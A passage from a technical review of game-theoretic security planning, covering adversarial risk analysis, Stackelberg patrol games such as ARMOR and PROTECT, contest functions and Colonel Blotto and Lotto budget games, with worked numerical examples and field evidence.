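where $\psi_D(d,a)$ is its expected utility when defence $d$ meets attack $a$. Utility is a score that reflects attitudes to risk as well as money. The attacker in each draw simply picks the best attack and does not randomise. The probabilities come from the defender's ignorance, unlike those of a mixed strategy.

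A small example in *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games* (Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can change the answer. A firm chooses among ten levels of protection, from 0 to 9, and a successful attack would cost it €7 million. The attacker gains €1.97 million from a success, loses €0.53 million from a failure and likes taking risks. Its utility from gaining $c$ million euros is $e^{kc}$, where a higher $k$ means a stronger taste for risk. If the firm knows that $k = 1$, its best choice is level 8, the cheapest level that deters the attacker.

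Suppose instead that the firm considers every value of $k$ between 0.5 and 1.5 equally likely. An attacker with $k$ above about 1.15 will attack at level 8. The results for the top three levels, in millions of euros, are:

| Level | Cost of protection | Chance that an attack succeeds | Probability of attack | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.40 | 10% | 84% | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 5% | 35% | 0.57 |
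| 9 | 0.50 | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Level 9 is now the best choice. The firm pays an extra €50,000 because it might be slightly wrong about the attacker, which cannot happen in the game with a known $k$.

### A firm that fears its competitor

*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to a simplified and disguised real case involving a Spanish document-management firm with 90 computers. The firm worries that its competitor will try to win over its customers by attacking its website with a distributed denial of service (DDoS), in which many computers flood a site with traffic until it stops working. The competitor can make up to 30 attempts, each taking a day.

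The firm doesn't know how the competitor sees the problem, so the analysts put distributions on the competitor's estimates of how long an attack would last, how much business it would win and how likely exposure would be. They also put one on its taste for risk, which they assumed was strong. They then solved the competitor's problem 1,000 times for each level of protection.

| DDoS protection (gigabits per second) | Price | Probability of attack | Average number of attempts |
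|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 100% | 28 |
| 2 | €2,400 | 100% | 28 |
| 5 | €3,600 | 100% | 27 |
| 10 | €4,800 | 100% | 21 |
| 1,000 | €12,000 | 0% | 0 |

These probabilities went into the firm's decision, along with the risks of fire and ordinary computer viruses. The analysts did not need to model motives for fire, so they used a fixed yearly probability of 2.2%, from local fire brigade records. The best combination was the largest DDoS protection, a firewall, a fire-protection system and comprehensive insurance. By the firm's utility function, the top three combinations are within about €2,000 of one another, while the worst is roughly €800,000 behind. Rios Insua and colleagues recommend checking whether small changes in the inputs would change the ranking, since many of the inputs are matters of judgement.

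The simulated competitor attacks mainly because the analysts assume that it likes to gamble on unlikely gains, so that assumption is worth checking. The firm estimates that an attempt has about a 3% chance of overwhelming 10 gigabits of protection and that a success would win the competitor about €41,000 of business, an average gain of €1,200 per attempt. Each attempt costs about €800 and carries a 0.2% chance of exposure, which would cost about €2.4 million, or an average of nearly €4,900 per attempt. A competitor interested only in average profit would not attack.

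If the competitor is not a gambler, the firm could buy the 10-gigabit protection and save €7,200. If it is, the firm would lose about €25,000 in business with the cheaper protection. The firm should therefore buy the larger system if it sees at least about a 30% chance that the competitor is a gambler.

Simplifying the model can also change the answer. In a reduced version of the case in *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021), the best protection is only 5 gigabits. The attacker still makes all 30 attempts, but these do so little harm that protection accounts for 3,600 of the defender's total cost of 3,605.

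### Guessing what the attacker expects

In these examples, the attacker sees the defence before acting. If both sides choose at the same time, the attacker has to guess what the defender will do. The defender must then estimate that guess, which may depend on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, and so on.

Level-k reasoning breaks this chain into steps. In the example of the guard with two gates to watch, a level-0 guard watches the north gate out of habit, without thinking about the attacker. A level-1 attacker expects this and goes to the south gate. A level-2 guard expects a level-1 attacker and watches the south gate. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) cites studies in which people rarely went beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess.

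Rios and Rios Insua stop the chain where the defender has no more information. There, the defender estimates the next probability directly, or uses a distribution that favours no answer, and then checks whether a different distribution would change the decision. In their example, the US government decides whether to put undercover marshals on flights, and the hijackers cannot see its choice. The government thinks there is an 80% chance that the hijackers can analyse its decision in detail, and it models their analysis in that case. It has no idea how the other kind of hijacker would reason, so it directly estimates how strongly they expect marshals.

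With the utilities in the example, a flight without marshals scores 100 if nobody attempts a hijacking and 28 on average if somebody does. With marshals, the scores are 80 and 72. Marshals are therefore worthwhile if the probability of an attempt is above about 31%. The chain of reasoning used to estimate that probability affects the decision only if it could move the estimate across this threshold.

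Banks and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is about the outcome once both sides have chosen, such as whether a hijacking succeeds. Epistemic uncertainty is about the opponent's aims, beliefs and resources. Concept uncertainty is about how the opponent makes decisions. The analyst can allow for several ways of deciding, for example by giving equal probability to an attacker who looks for an equilibrium, one who acts without strategy and one who reasons at level 1. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) takes a similar approach to routing a convoy through a city during an insurgency. The planner puts probabilities on different types of opponent, and in a designed experiment the planner did better by using adversarial risk analysis.

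### Strengths and weaknesses

The most serious complaint against game theory in this field is that it assumes common knowledge, when attackers conceal what they want and know. This matters less when the defender moves first. Banks and colleagues show that adversarial risk analysis then leads to the same defence as a Bayesian game with the same probabilities. The two methods differ in where the probabilities come from and whether the attacker must hold the same ones. When both sides move at once, the methods can give different answers.

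A game can also have several equilibria, and two players who aim for different ones may end up in neither. Adversarial risk analysis avoids this problem because it needs only the defender's forecast of what the attacker will do, though that forecast can be wrong.

In a zero-sum game, the attacker does the most damaging thing possible, but this isn't true of equilibrium in general. In the inspection game, for example, the attacker pursues its own gain and stays away when it would gain nothing by attacking. Banks and colleagues also criticize game theory as pessimistic, because they say it assumes the most damaging attack and so recommends expensive protection, but this criticism is fairer when applied to robust choice. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) separates worst-case risk from equilibrium risk for mobile networks, using the first to find the performance that a network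 can guarantee and the second for attackers with aims of their own.

The main complaint against adversarial risk analysis is that it requires too much judgement. Banks and colleagues count four sets of inputs for standard game theory, which are each side's preferences and each side's beliefs about outcomes. They count five for adversarial risk analysis with a level-1 opponent and seven with a level-2 opponent, and most of these are distributions over things the defender cannot observe. Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019) say in *Insider threat modeling* that, with $n$ players, adversarial risk analysis needs only $n-1$ distributions, one for each opponent, while a Bayesian game needs $n(n-1)$. But their count treats each forecast of an opponent as a single item, however much modelling it requires.

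Asking experts for the forecast directly isn't easy either. Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, applied the competing methods to screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They found it hard to judge what attackers would do, especially once attackers adapt to the screening, and concluded that adversarial risk analysis helps by breaking the judgement into parts. Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, recommend adversarial risk analysis for the same reason.

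Breaking a judgement into parts does not guarantee that the parts are right. In Ekin and colleagues' example, an attacker with $k$ above about 2.1 would attack even at level 9. A firm that draws $k$ only from values between 0.5 and 1.5 will miss this possibility, however many draws it makes.

Computing time is a further problem. El-Amine (2021), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, calculated the computation needed when each side divides its resources among several targets in steps of 10%. An exact solution takes over 1 million computations for two targets and about 10 quadrillion for five. Most published examples are small for this reason. El-Amine proposes a faster approximate method, and Ekin and colleagues have another that searches for good decisions during the simulation instead of testing each one in turn. Large games are also hard to solve,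 so the size of a problem is seldom a reason to prefer either game theory or adversarial risk analysis.

### Choosing a method

A sensible first step is to calculate the probability of attack at which the decision would change, such as the 31% for the air marshals. If every reasonable estimate is on the same side of that threshold, a fixed probability is good enough. It is also right for fires, viruses that spread indiscriminately, and attackers who would act the same way whatever the defender did.

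An equilibrium model is more useful when the two sides meet repeatedly and can learn each other's aims, or when the defender wants to know how well a plan would work once the attacker has figured it out. Adversarial risk analysis makes better use of the defender's intelligence about a particular attacker when that intelligence has important gaps. The extra work is easiest to justify for a large decision that is hard to reverse. A defender that cannot justify any distribution over the attacker's aims can make a robust choice instead, provided it can afford the extra protection.

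## Placing limited defences when the attacker can watch

An airport police force has a fixed number of officers and dogs on any given day and must decide where to put them. An attacker who watches the terminal for a few weeks can learn how often the dogs come past, but cannot learn where they will be tomorrow if the police draw each day's schedule at random. A Stackelberg security game models this situation. The defender first chooses the probability of each schedule, and the attacker learns these probabilities and then picks a target.

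### The model

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) analyses a game in which the defender has more targets than guards. A guard can be a patrol, a checkpoint or a sensor. The coverage probability $c_i$ is the chance that target $i$ has a guard when the attack comes. If each guard can protect any single target, the defender can choose any coverage probabilities that add up to no more than the number of guards.

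Each side has two payoffs for each target, one if the target has a guard ($U^c$) and one if it does not ($U^u$). The attacker's expected payoff from attacking target $i$ is

$$U_a(i) = c_i\,U_a^c(i) + (1-c_i)\,U_a^u(i),$$

and the defender's has the same form. The payoffs do not depend on where the other guards were, which keeps the problem small. Three dog teams can cover eight terminals in 56 ways, but the defender has only eight probabilities to choose.

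The attacker attacks one target, unlike in Colonel Blotto games, where both sides divide a budget among many. To solve the game, the defender takes these steps:

1. Pick a target and suppose that the attacker will choose it.
2. Consider only coverage probabilities that make this target at least as attractive to the attacker as any other. Among these, find the ones that give the defender the highest expected payoff. This is a linear programme, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly.
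3. Repeat for every target and keep the best result.
4. Draw each day's placement at random, in line with the chosen probabilities.

The result is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The defender chooses the best probabilities given how the attacker will respond, and the attacker responds optimally to them. If several targets are equally good for the attacker, the attacker chooses the one that is best for the defender. The defender can usually induce this choice by moving a tiny amount of coverage.

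### One guard and two targets

Suppose a defender has one guard for two targets. The defender loses 10 if the attacker hits the first target unguarded, 4 if the attacker hits the second unguarded, and nothing if the guard is there. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses. If the guard always stays at the first target, the attacker hits the second and the defender loses 4.

If the guard is at the first target with probability $c$, the attacker expects to gain $10(1-c)$ from attacking the first target and $4c$ from attacking the second. These are equal when $c = 5/7$, or about 71%, and the defender's expected loss is then 2.86. With any other value of $c$, the attacker can expect more than 2.86 from one of the targets, so the defender expects to lose more.

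Now suppose the attacker gains only 5 from the first target and still gains 4 from the second, while the defender's losses stay the same. The attacker is indifferent when $5(1-c) = 4c$, which gives $c = 5/9$, or about 56%. At that coverage, the defender loses 4.44 on average if the attacker chooses the first target and 2.22 if it chooses the second. With slightly more coverage on the first target, the attacker strictly prefers the second, so the defender can keep its average loss very close to 2.22.

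If both sides move at once, the coverage is the same but the loss is higher:

| | Coverage of first target | Share of attacks on first target | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker sees the probabilities first | 56% | 0% | 2.22 |
| Both sides move at once | 56% | 29% | 2.86 |

Korzhyk and colleagues proved that, apart from some borderline cases, the coverage is the same in the two games when the guards are interchangeable and each can protect any single target. The gain comes entirely from the attacker's behaviour. When both sides move at once, if the attacker always chose the second target, the defender would move the guard there. In equilibrium, the attacker therefore hits the first target 2/7 of the time, which makes the defender indifferent about where to put the guard.

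A defender who commits can no longer move the guard. The attacker can then choose the second target every time, where the defender loses less. In this example, that shift reduces the defender's loss by 0.63. Commitment makes no difference when the attacker's gains are 10 and 4, because both sides then place the same value on each target and the loss is 2.86 with or without commitment.

Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir showed that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium. But committing to a fixed choice can be a disaster, as Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) note in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*. A player who must announce "rock" in rock, paper, scissors will lose.

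### What to disclose and what to leave open

The defender in the example gains if the attacker knows that the guard is at the first target 56% of the time. If the attacker can also see where the guard is today, the expected loss rises to 6.67, which is more than if the guard always stayed at the first target. A police force can therefore publish the probabilities it uses to assign patrols, but should keep each day's assignments secret.

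Vicki Bier, Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson reached a similar conclusion for fixed defences such as barriers in *Choosing What to Protect* (2007). In their model, the defender does not know which locations the attacker values most, and the attacker sees how well each one is protected. The defender does better with a public allocation than a secret one, because visible protection at the most valuable locations sends the attacker elsewhere. Bier and Jun Zhuang later examined cases in which secrecy or deception is better, such as when the defender has private information that its choices would reveal.

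Bier and her co-authors also found that the defender should sometimes leave a location undefended or refuse a free improvement. Suppose the defender loses 10 and the attacker gains 4 from an attack on site A, while the defender loses 4 and the attacker gains 5 from an attack on site B. With no protection, the attacker chooses B and the defender loses 4. A free lock that halves the chance of success at B would reduce the attacker's expected gain there to 2.5. The attacker would then switch to A, and the defender would lose 10.

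Bier and her co-authors favour having a central authority, rather than local ones, place the defences, because a town that pays for its own barriers has no reason to care where the attacker goes instead.

A target can also go without a guard because the attacker has better options. In the guard example, the attacker expects 2.22 from either target. A third target worth 2 to the attacker would get no coverage, even if the defender would lose 100 there. Few defenders would be comfortable leaving it unguarded, and rightly so, because the estimate of the attacker's gain may be slightly too low.

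### Attackers who see badly, want something else or make mistakes

The best coverage is often the same whether or not the attacker can see it, which helps because some attackers will not watch and undercover officers are hard to observe. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the defender's Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy whenever a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of those targets. They also proved that if there are several Nash equilibria, the defender can safely use its strategy from any of them, even if the attacker uses a strategy from another.

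Dog patrols at an airport meet this condition, but air marshals do not, because they have to fly complete tours. In one example, a marshal can cover either flights 1 and 2 or flights 3 and 4. The attacker is interested only in the first pair, and the defender much prefers an attack on flight 1 to one on flight 2. If the marshal always covered the first pair, the attacker would choose flight 2. When the attacker can see the probabilities, the defender therefore sends the marshal on flights 3 and 4 half the time, although nobody would attack them. This wastes half of the marshal's time if the attacker can't see the probabilities. Such cases were extremely rare in Korzhyk and colleagues' simulated games with one attack, but fairly common when the attacker could hit several targets at once.

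An attacker who misjudges the coverage they observe is a bigger problem. In the guard example with attacker gains of 5 and 4, an attacker who mistakes 56% coverage for 50% will choose the first target, and the defender's expected loss doubles to 4.44. The defender can reduce this risk by covering the first target more heavily. With 60% coverage, the expected loss is 2.40 unless the attacker underestimates the coverage by more than about four percentage points and switches to the first target. With 71% coverage, the expected loss is 2.86 whichever target the attacker picks.

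That 71% coverage also protects a defender that is wrong about what the attacker wants. If the defender chooses 56% because it believes the gains are 5 and 4, but they are actually 10 and 4, its expected loss is 4.44. A defender who can put probabilities on different types of attacker, as in adversarial risk analysis, can do better than by planning for the worst case. If the gains are 10 and 4 with probability $r$, and otherwise 5 and 4, the expected loss is $2.22 + 2.22r$ with 56% coverage and 2.86 with 71%, so the lower coverage is better when $r$ is below about 29%. Exact solutions for games with many attacker types are practical only when the games are small.

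Korzhyk and colleagues add that players need to know less in a Stackelberg game than in a simultaneous one. The defender must still know the attacker's payoffs, but the attacker only has to see the coverage and does not need to know the defender's payoffs.

People also make mistakes when they choose. In the quantal response model, an attacker is more likely to pick better targets but does not always pick the best one. The probability of an attack on target $i$ is

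$$q_i = \frac{e^{\lambda U_a(i)}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda U_a(j)}}.$$

When $\lambda$ is zero, the attacker picks at random, and as $\lambda$ grows, the attacker comes closer to always picking the best target. At 56% coverage in the guard example, both targets look equally good, so this attacker picks each half the time and the expected loss is 3.33. If $\lambda$ is 1.5, the best coverage is about two thirds, which lowers the expected loss to 2.79.

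In *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond*, Shieh, An and colleagues (2012) used this model to design US Coast Guard patrols. Coast Guard experts ruled out attackers who were perfectly rational or entirely random, which left a $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 4, and the researchers chose 1.5. In simulations, the resulting patrols did better over that range than patrols designed for a perfectly rational attacker. They kept this advantage when the simulated attackers misjudged the coverage, when crews missed parts of their patrols and when the payoffs were wrong. But every simulated attacker followed the quantal response formula, so the results measure how much the defender gains if terrorists behave that way, which the simulations cannot test.

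### Too many schedules

There are about 17 trillion ways to put 10 air marshals on 100 flights. Working with each target's probability of being covered avoids most of this complexity when each guard protects one target. The difficulty returns when air marshals fly tours of several flights, because some combinations of probabilities look feasible but match no legal set of tours.

One answer is to merge equivalent schedules. Shieh and colleagues grouped nearby targets in Boston into nine patrol areas, then treated patrols as one if they visited the same areas and did the same work there. This cut the memory needed for patrols of up to 90 minutes from 540 megabytes to 20. Another answer is to solve the game with a few schedules, add those that would most improve the result, and repeat until no other schedule would improve it.

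Even so, *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017) reports that an earlier method for scheduling air marshals could handle at most 200 flights, when about 3,500 international flights left the United States each day. It offers a faster method meant for the whole country. In the test games of *GUARD* (2025), a framework for building realistic security games, good solutions often randomise over a large share of the schedules considered, so it isn't safe to simplify the problem by keeping only a handful of them.

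The same difficulty arises in computer and sensor networks. In *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, the defender chooses which links to monitor, what kind of sensor to use on each, and whether to process the data locally or on a server. A budget, the server's capacity and a limit on false alarms constrain these choices. The attacker chooses routes to one or more targets. If the sensor on link $e$ detects the attacker with probability $p_e$, the chance of getting through a route undetected is the product of $(1-p_e)$ over its links.

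An attacker who can see the sensors can find the best route easily. The chance of passing along a route undetected is the product of the chances for each link. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the problem is the same as finding the shortest route on a map. An attacker who knows only how often the defender uses each plan has a harder problem, because the sensors along a route may be on or off together. Suppose the defender tosses a coin and puts perfect sensors on both links of a route or on neither. The attacker then has a 50% chance of passing both links undetected, but multiplying the 50% chances for each link would give 25%.

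Finding the attacker's best routes in this case is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every large network. Choosing the defender's best plan is NP-hard even when the attacker can see the sensors. On networks small enough to check every plan, the study's approximate methods were on average 3.64% from the best answer when the attacker saw the sensors and less than 0.5% from it when the defender randomised. On larger networks there was no exact answer to compare with.

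### Systems in use and how well they work

Milind Tambe's group built the best-known working systems. They are hard to test because attacks are rare and, as Tambe (2012) observes in *Evaluating Deployed Decision-Support Systems for Security*, nobody can rely on adversaries to cooperate. In *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) warn that computer scientists' usual tests, such as running times and proofs of optimality, may be largely irrelevant.

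ARMOR calculates how often to put a checkpoint on each road into Los Angeles airport and how often to send dogs to each of the eight terminals. Security experts supplied the payoffs for several types of attacker. From August 2007 to January 2009, officers at ARMOR's checkpoints inspected 285,589 vehicles, according to Jain and colleagues. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the police used ARMOR for ten years and that seizures of guns and drugs rose significantly after they started using it. The rise is weak evidence that ARMOR worked, because there was no similar airport for comparison, and seizures can also rise when officers search more vehicles or more people are smuggling. The police were also trying to stop terrorists, and seizures are a poor measure of that.

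**Air marshals.** IRIS, in use since 2009, assigns marshals to tours of international flights. One test covered 2,571 flights in a week, and users would have had to enter 10,284 payoffs, four for each flight. IRIS instead calculates the payoffs from features of the flights, so users had to enter only 114 numbers. The calculation is based on threat, vulnerability and consequence, the three factors in the formula that Cox criticised, so some of his objections may apply to the game's inputs. Perrault and colleagues report that the Transportation Security Administration evaluated IRIS independently and found it useful, but they give no figures.

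PROTECT has scheduled Coast Guard patrols in Boston since April 2011. Before then, crews made few patrols on one day of the week and many on another, and did not consistently favour the most valuable targets. Shieh and colleagues show that both problems largely disappeared after the change. A Coast Guard team playing the part of terrorists judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also began to report illicit activity, although they had no more boats than before and there were no earlier documented reports. However, crews received better guidance on how to patrol at the same time, so the schedules may not account for all of the improvement. The data clearly show that patrols became less predictable, but they do not establish that the port became safer.

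Fare evasion on the Los Angeles metro happens every day, so it is much easier to study than rare attacks. The first patrol schedules failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers. In *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues replaced them with plans that give officers a new schedule from wherever they are. In simulations, a 5% chance of interruption raised fare evasion from 11% to 74% when officers abandoned an interrupted schedule, but made almost no difference with the new plans.

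In a later test over 21 weekdays on a line with 22 stations, a team of two officers used game-theoretic schedules on 11 days and uniformly random ones on 10, without knowing which was which. The officers could leave a schedule they thought was poor, and did so on eight of the ten random days but on none of the game-theoretic days.

| Average per 30 minutes | Game-theoretic | Random |
|---|---|---|
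| Passengers checked | 96.8 | 60.9 |
| Evaders caught | 15.5 | 9.6 |
| Evaders caught per 100 passengers checked | 16.0 | 15.7 |

The difference in evaders caught is large and statistically significant. But the last row, calculated from the other two, shows that the share of checked passengers who were caught hardly rose. Officers caught more evaders because the schedules sent them to busier trains and stations. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that they had no time to test the obvious alternative of keeping officers at the most crowded places, and that 21 days of short patrols gave passengers too little time to learn the pattern. They expect passengers to learn a fixed deployment eventually, which is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

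This is nevertheless the strongest field evidence for the patrol systems. According to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), field evaluation was a major open challenge before the metro project. Neither the metro test nor the Boston patrols can show the value of steering an attacker, because both used zero-sum games, in which commitment gains the defender nothing against a perfectly rational attacker.

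The metro project also included a counter-terrorism exercise with 80 officers at 10 stations, which Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues (2014) describe in *Security Games in the Field*. Observers rated security higher on 11 of 12 questions when the officers followed the computer's schedules than when they followed human-made ones. However, the officers used the human-made schedules first, so they may have improved with practice.

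**Wildlife patrols.** PAWS predicts where poachers will set snares and plans ranger patrols around the predictions. In Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, rangers spent a month in two rarely patrolled areas that an early version had marked as high-risk. They found three sets of snares, more than in 91% of earlier months. In a later eight-month test of 27 areas, rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked in areas with high predicted risk as in those with low predicted risk. Perrault and colleagues present these as tests of the predictions, and they are good evidence for them. Neither test compared game-theoretic patrols with ordinary ones or measured whether poachers moved elsewhere once the rangers came.

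## Spending against an attacker who also spends

Attackers in the patrol games choose only where to strike. A criminal group that wants a firm's customer records can also choose how much to spend on hiring better hackers or buying more stolen passwords, so the firm must set its budget knowing that the group will set one too. Ebel and Mitra's attacker saw the defence before paying for repeated attempts, but often neither side can see what the other is spending.

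### A contest over one asset

Let the defender put in effort $x$ and the attacker effort $X$. The simplest contest function gives the defender a share $x/(x+X)$ of the asset. This share can mean the fraction the defender keeps or its chance of keeping everything. *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems* (Hausken, 2007) gives the example of two forces fighting over a road. If the defenders' share is 0.65, 65% of the traffic gets through.

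Suppose the asset is worth $V$ to both sides, and a unit of effort costs the defender $c$ and the attacker $C$. Their payoffs are

$$\frac{x}{x+X}V - cx \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{X}{x+X}V - CX.$$

Each side adds effort until the last unit gains exactly what it costs:

$$\frac{VX}{(x+X)^2} = c, \qquad \frac{Vx}{(x+X)^2} = C.$$

Dividing one equation by the other gives $cx = CX$, so both sides spend the same amount of money, even if one gets much more effort for it. The equilibrium efforts are

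$$x^* = \frac{VC}{(c+C)^2}, \qquad X^* = \frac{Vc}{(c+C)^2}.$$

If the asset is worth 100 and both sides have a unit cost of 1, each side spends 25. The defender keeps half the asset and has 25 left after paying for its defence. The table shows the results when only the attacker's unit cost changes.

| Attacker's unit cost | Defence spending | Attack effort | Share kept | Defender's net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
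| 2 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 67% | 44.4 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50% | 25.0 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 33% | 11.1 |
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 82.6 | 9% | 0.8 |

When the cost of a unit of attack effort falls from 1 to 0.5, the defender spends less on defence, and its net value drops from 25 to about 11. It spends less because extra defence helps most when both sides exert equal effort. When each side's effort is 25, the defender's last unit of effort saves exactly the 1 that it costs. Once attack effort rises to 44, that same unit saves only 0.92, so the defender cuts back.

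Cheaper attacks raise defence spending when the attacker starts out at a cost disadvantage, as the first two rows show. Spending peaks when the two unit costs are equal and falls if attacks become cheaper still. A defender that spends 22 may therefore be keeping either two thirds or one third of its asset, and its budget alone is not enough to tell which.

Hausken found the same rise and fall in an earlier paper, *Income, interdependence, and substitution effects affecting incentives for security investment* (2006), for a firm facing a fixed level of attack. With an asset worth 100 and a unit cost of 1, the firm spends most when attack effort is 25 and nothing once it reaches 100. He adds that legal requirements may force the firm to keep spending anyway. His evidence for the pattern is indirect. He cites studies of computer viruses at Japanese firms in which investment rose and then fell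 as vulnerability increased, but they measured vulnerability by the number of e-mail accounts.

The defender gains a lot from making attacks more expensive. Raising the attacker's cost from 1 to 2 lifts the defender's net value from 25 to 44. Halving the attacker's reward, for example by making stolen data harder to sell, has the same effect because the attacker's effort depends on the ratio of cost to reward.

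The order of moves matters here too. If the attacker sees the defence before choosing its effort, and its unit cost is 0.5, the defender does best to spend only 12.5. The defender then nets 12.5, compared with 11.1 when both sides choose at once. If the attacker's unit cost is 2, the defender does best to spend 50, which keeps the attacker away and nets the defender 50 instead of 44.4.

In a more general contest function, $x^m/(x^m+X^m)$, the exponent $m$ sets how decisive a small advantage in effort is. When $m$ is zero, effort makes no difference, and when $m$ is very large, whoever tries slightly harder wins everything. Hausken associates low values with the trenches and machine guns of the First World War, when neither side could easily gain an advantage, and high values with the tanks and aircraft of the Second. With equal unit costs of 1 and an asset worth 100, each side spends $25m$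 and nets $50 - 25m$. At $m = 2$, the two sides together spend as much as the asset is worth. Above $m = 2$, no pair of fixed efforts is an equilibrium, so the players have to randomise.

Contest functions suit decisions about a total budget against an opponent who adjusts, such as a bank's yearly spending against organised card fraud. Their implications at low spending are the main thing to check. Protection depends only on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, so spending 2 dollars against 1 gives the same protection as spending 2 million against 1 million, and an undefended asset is lost to any attack. A contest function is the wrong choice if a firm's records show that a few basic precautions stop most attacks no matter how hard attackers try.

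### Fixed budgets spread over many sites

In a Colonel Blotto game, each side has a fixed budget to divide among several contests, and whoever commits more to a contest wins all of it. Neither side gains by saving money, so each only has to decide how to divide its budget. According to *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), Émile Borel formulated the first such game in 1921, and Gross and Wagner introduced the name in a 1950 memorandum for the US Air Force.

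Suppose each side has 6 units for three equally valuable sites. If the attacker knows the defender will put 2 units at each site, it can put 3 at two of them and win both. No other fixed split does better, because the two least protected sites never have more than 4 units between them, and the attacker can win both by ignoring the third. By randomising the split, the defender can expect to keep half the total value.

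The right way to randomise is hard to find because the amounts must add up to the budget every time. Brian Roberson solved the game for unequal budgets and three or more equally valuable sites only in 2006, and there is still no general solution when the sites' values differ as well. The General Lotto game avoids the difficulty by requiring each side to stay within its budget only on average. Let $D$ be the defender's budget, $A$ the attacker's and $\alpha = A/D$. In equilibrium, the defender keeps a fraction of the total value equal to

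$$L(\alpha) = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{\alpha}{2} & \text{if } \alpha \le 1, \\[2mm] \dfrac{1}{2\alpha} & \text{if } \alpha > 1. \end{cases}$$

A defender with twice the attacker's budget keeps 75% of the total value, and one with half the attacker's budget keeps 25%. These shares don't depend on the number of sites or their individual values.

Suppose the attacker's budget $A$ is larger than the defender's budget $D$. The attacker sets its average effort at each site in proportion to the site's value, then draws the actual effort at random, with every amount from zero to twice the average equally likely. Each unit of defence then protects the same expected value at any site, up to the most the attacker would ever commit there. The defender therefore gains nothing by favouring particular sites, and on average keeps $D/(2A)$ of the total value.

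Paarporn and Marden report that the Lotto result approximates Colonel Blotto well when there are about ten or more sites. With only a few sites, a Lotto plan may require more guards on some days than the defender employs.

Defences that cannot move are worth less in these games, because the attacker can see them and plan around them. If both sides have equal total budgets, a formula in Paarporn and Marden gives the defender these shares when it spends part of its budget on fixed, visible defences and can still move the rest:

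| Part of the budget in fixed defences | Share of value kept |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Half | 46% |
| Four fifths | 37.5% |
| All | 0% |

If all the defender's resources are fixed in place, the attacker can match the defence at each site and win every one. A small mobile reserve therefore provides most of the protection.

Colonel Blotto and General Lotto games are suited to deciding where a defender should send inspectors, security analysts, or other staff and equipment that can move between sites, when the attacker can strike many sites at once. They are a poor fit if the defender could spend the money on something else, because unspent money has no value in these games. Deciding how large the budget should be requires a model in which spending has a cost.

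### When one breach loses the whole system

An intruder who gets into one computer can sometimes take over an entire network. The defender must then win every contest, and the attacker needs only one. In the General Lotto version with $n$ vulnerabilities, Paarporn and Marden give the defender's equilibrium probability of keeping the system secure as

$$L\!\left(\frac{nA}{D}\right).$$

Defending $n$ vulnerabilities when the attacker needs to breach only one is equivalent to defending a single vulnerability against an attacker with $n$ times the budget. With equal budgets and ten vulnerabilities, the system stays secure only 5% of the time. The defender needs ten times the attacker's budget for a 50% chance of keeping it secure, and fifty times for a 90% chance. The defender's best strategy is to choose one level of protection at random and apply it to every vulnerability, while the attacker's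 is to spend everything on one vulnerability chosen at random.

Hausken found a similar disadvantage when both sides choose how much to spend. In the contest worth 100 with unit costs of 1, a defender with one component to protect nets 25. A defender that has two components and needs both still spends 25 in total, but the system survives only a quarter of the time and the defender nets nothing. With more components, Hausken concludes that the defender gives up and the attacker wins with almost no effort. That outcome isn't stable, because the defender would then gain by starting to defend again.

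Backups shift the advantage from the attacker to the defender. If any one of ten copies of a file is enough, the attacker has to destroy all ten, and with equal budgets the defender succeeds 95% of the time. This assumes that each copy needs a separate attack, which may not be true if all ten share one administrator's password.

The weakest-link formula helps an analyst decide whether to remove entry points or add protection to them, because halving $n$ has the same effect as doubling the budget. But counting fifty flaws on one server as fifty contests instead of one makes the required budget fifty times larger. The analyst should therefore first establish which flaws an attacker could use separately and whether each would open the whole system.

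Defenders also have different kinds of resources. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026) studies a defender with a specialist resource that works against only one type of attack and a generalist resource that works against both. For example, the specialist resource could be an e-mail filter that stops phishing, and the generalist resource could be a team of analysts who can work on phishing or malware. The attacker has separate budgets, $A_1$ for phishing and $A_2$ for malware, and needs only one of the two attacks to succeed. The defender has $D_1$ units of filtering and $D_2$ units of analysts' time, and assigns a fraction $s$ of the analysts' time to phishing. A unit of analysts' time is worth $w_1$ units of protection against phishing and $w_2$ against malware.

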